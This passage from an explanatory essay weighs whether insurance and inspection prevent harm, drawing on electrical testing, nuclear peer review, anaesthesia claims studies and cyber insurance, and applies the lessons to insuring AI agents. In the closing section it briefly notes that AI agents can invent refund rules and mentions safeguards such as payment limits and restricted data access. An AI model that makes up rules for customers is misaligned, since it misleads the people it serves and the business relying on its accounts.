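Insurance may do little to reduce cyber crime. Trout and colleagues write that insurers have struggled to control or price criminal attacks, partly because of "third-party moral hazard", where insurance encourages somebody other than the policyholder to cause the loss. For example, a criminal may demand a larger ransom from a company whose insurer will pay it. A security check helps the company keep the criminal out but doesn't remove that incentive. Trout and colleagues also say that cyber insurers took decades to learn which protections work, though they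 hope AI insurers can learn faster.

Jarnecki told The Record that market incentives hadn't been shown to work for the security of software products, and that the government had offered many rewards for better security but no penalties. The evidence of prevention is stronger for workplace inspections, which come with an order to fix the fault and the threat of a fine.

### Electricity, nuclear power and anaesthesia

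Advocates of AI insurance often cite successes in older kinds of insurance. These are useful examples of what insurers can do, but none has a comparison group, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from checking.

**Electrical equipment.** Insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 because new electrical equipment was causing fires. Its engineers tested samples of products and marked those that met its standards. Trout and colleagues report that insurers came to use the mark to decide whether to cover a building's equipment, and that lawmakers later wrote the standards into law. Electrical equipment became much safer over the following decades, but manufacturers also developed better insulation, cities adopted wiring rules, and electricians gained experience. Electric light also replaced gas lamps and candles, which would have reduced fires even without the laboratory.

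**Nuclear power.** After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. Its teams, which include staff from other companies, visit each plant every few years and examine both the equipment and how people run it. Unplanned shutdowns became much rarer over the next two decades, but during that time the federal regulator also tightened its rules, and operators improved their training and learned from experience. Every American operator joined the institute, so there are no uninspected plants to compare with.

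**Anaesthesia.** In the 1980s, American anaesthetists started the Closed Claims Project to study insurers' files on finished malpractice cases. The project examined past losses and didn't certify doctors or hospitals. By reading many files together, the researchers could see patterns that a single hospital would miss, such as patients running short of oxygen without anyone noticing. Trout and colleagues credit the project with contributing to a sharp fall in deaths, lower premiums and a larger insurance market. But blood-oxygen monitors came into wide use at about the same time, along with safer drugs and better training. The claims files helped show why the monitors were needed, though the monitors would probably have saved lives even without that evidence.

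Trout and colleagues also say that insurers' engineers helped to bring about a 50% fall in workplace injury rates between 1926 and 1945, and that the insurers' crash-test institute contributed to a 90% fall in road deaths per mile over the 20th century. Both figures include the effects of better technology, and the second also covers decades before the institute existed. The random inspections in California and the federal lottery suggest that a single check achieves much less than these long-term trends might lead an insurer to expect.

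### What carries over to AI

The clearest successes involved hazards that people already knew how to fix. An inspector who finds a saw without a guard can tell the employer to fit one, and the guard will protect everyone who uses the saw. Some faults in AI agents have similar fixes, such as restricting which customer records the shop's agent can open. But no known fix yet stops an agent from inventing refund rules.

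Inspection also works better when hazards stay the same. A saw that is dangerous in March will be dangerous in the same way in September, which is probably one reason the effect of a single inspection in California could last five years. AI agents change too often for an insurer to expect the effect of one check to last that long.

Cyber security is more like AI in this respect, because attackers adapt and software changes. Yet the five protections in Cyber Essentials have stayed largely the same since 2014 because, as Anne W explains, even sophisticated attackers keep exploiting basic weaknesses. Some safeguards for AI agents, such as payment limits and restricted access to data, may remain useful for as long, even as the models change.

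Repeated inspection is the easiest feature to copy for AI systems. A federal workplace inspection cost $3,400 and required travel to the site, while 5,000 simulated conversations would cost $500 at the price assumed earlier. But the inspectors in California and the regulator in the Gujarat pollution experiment could punish a company that did not fix a fault. An AI verifier can only report the fault, so the insurer would have to make the repair a condition of cover.
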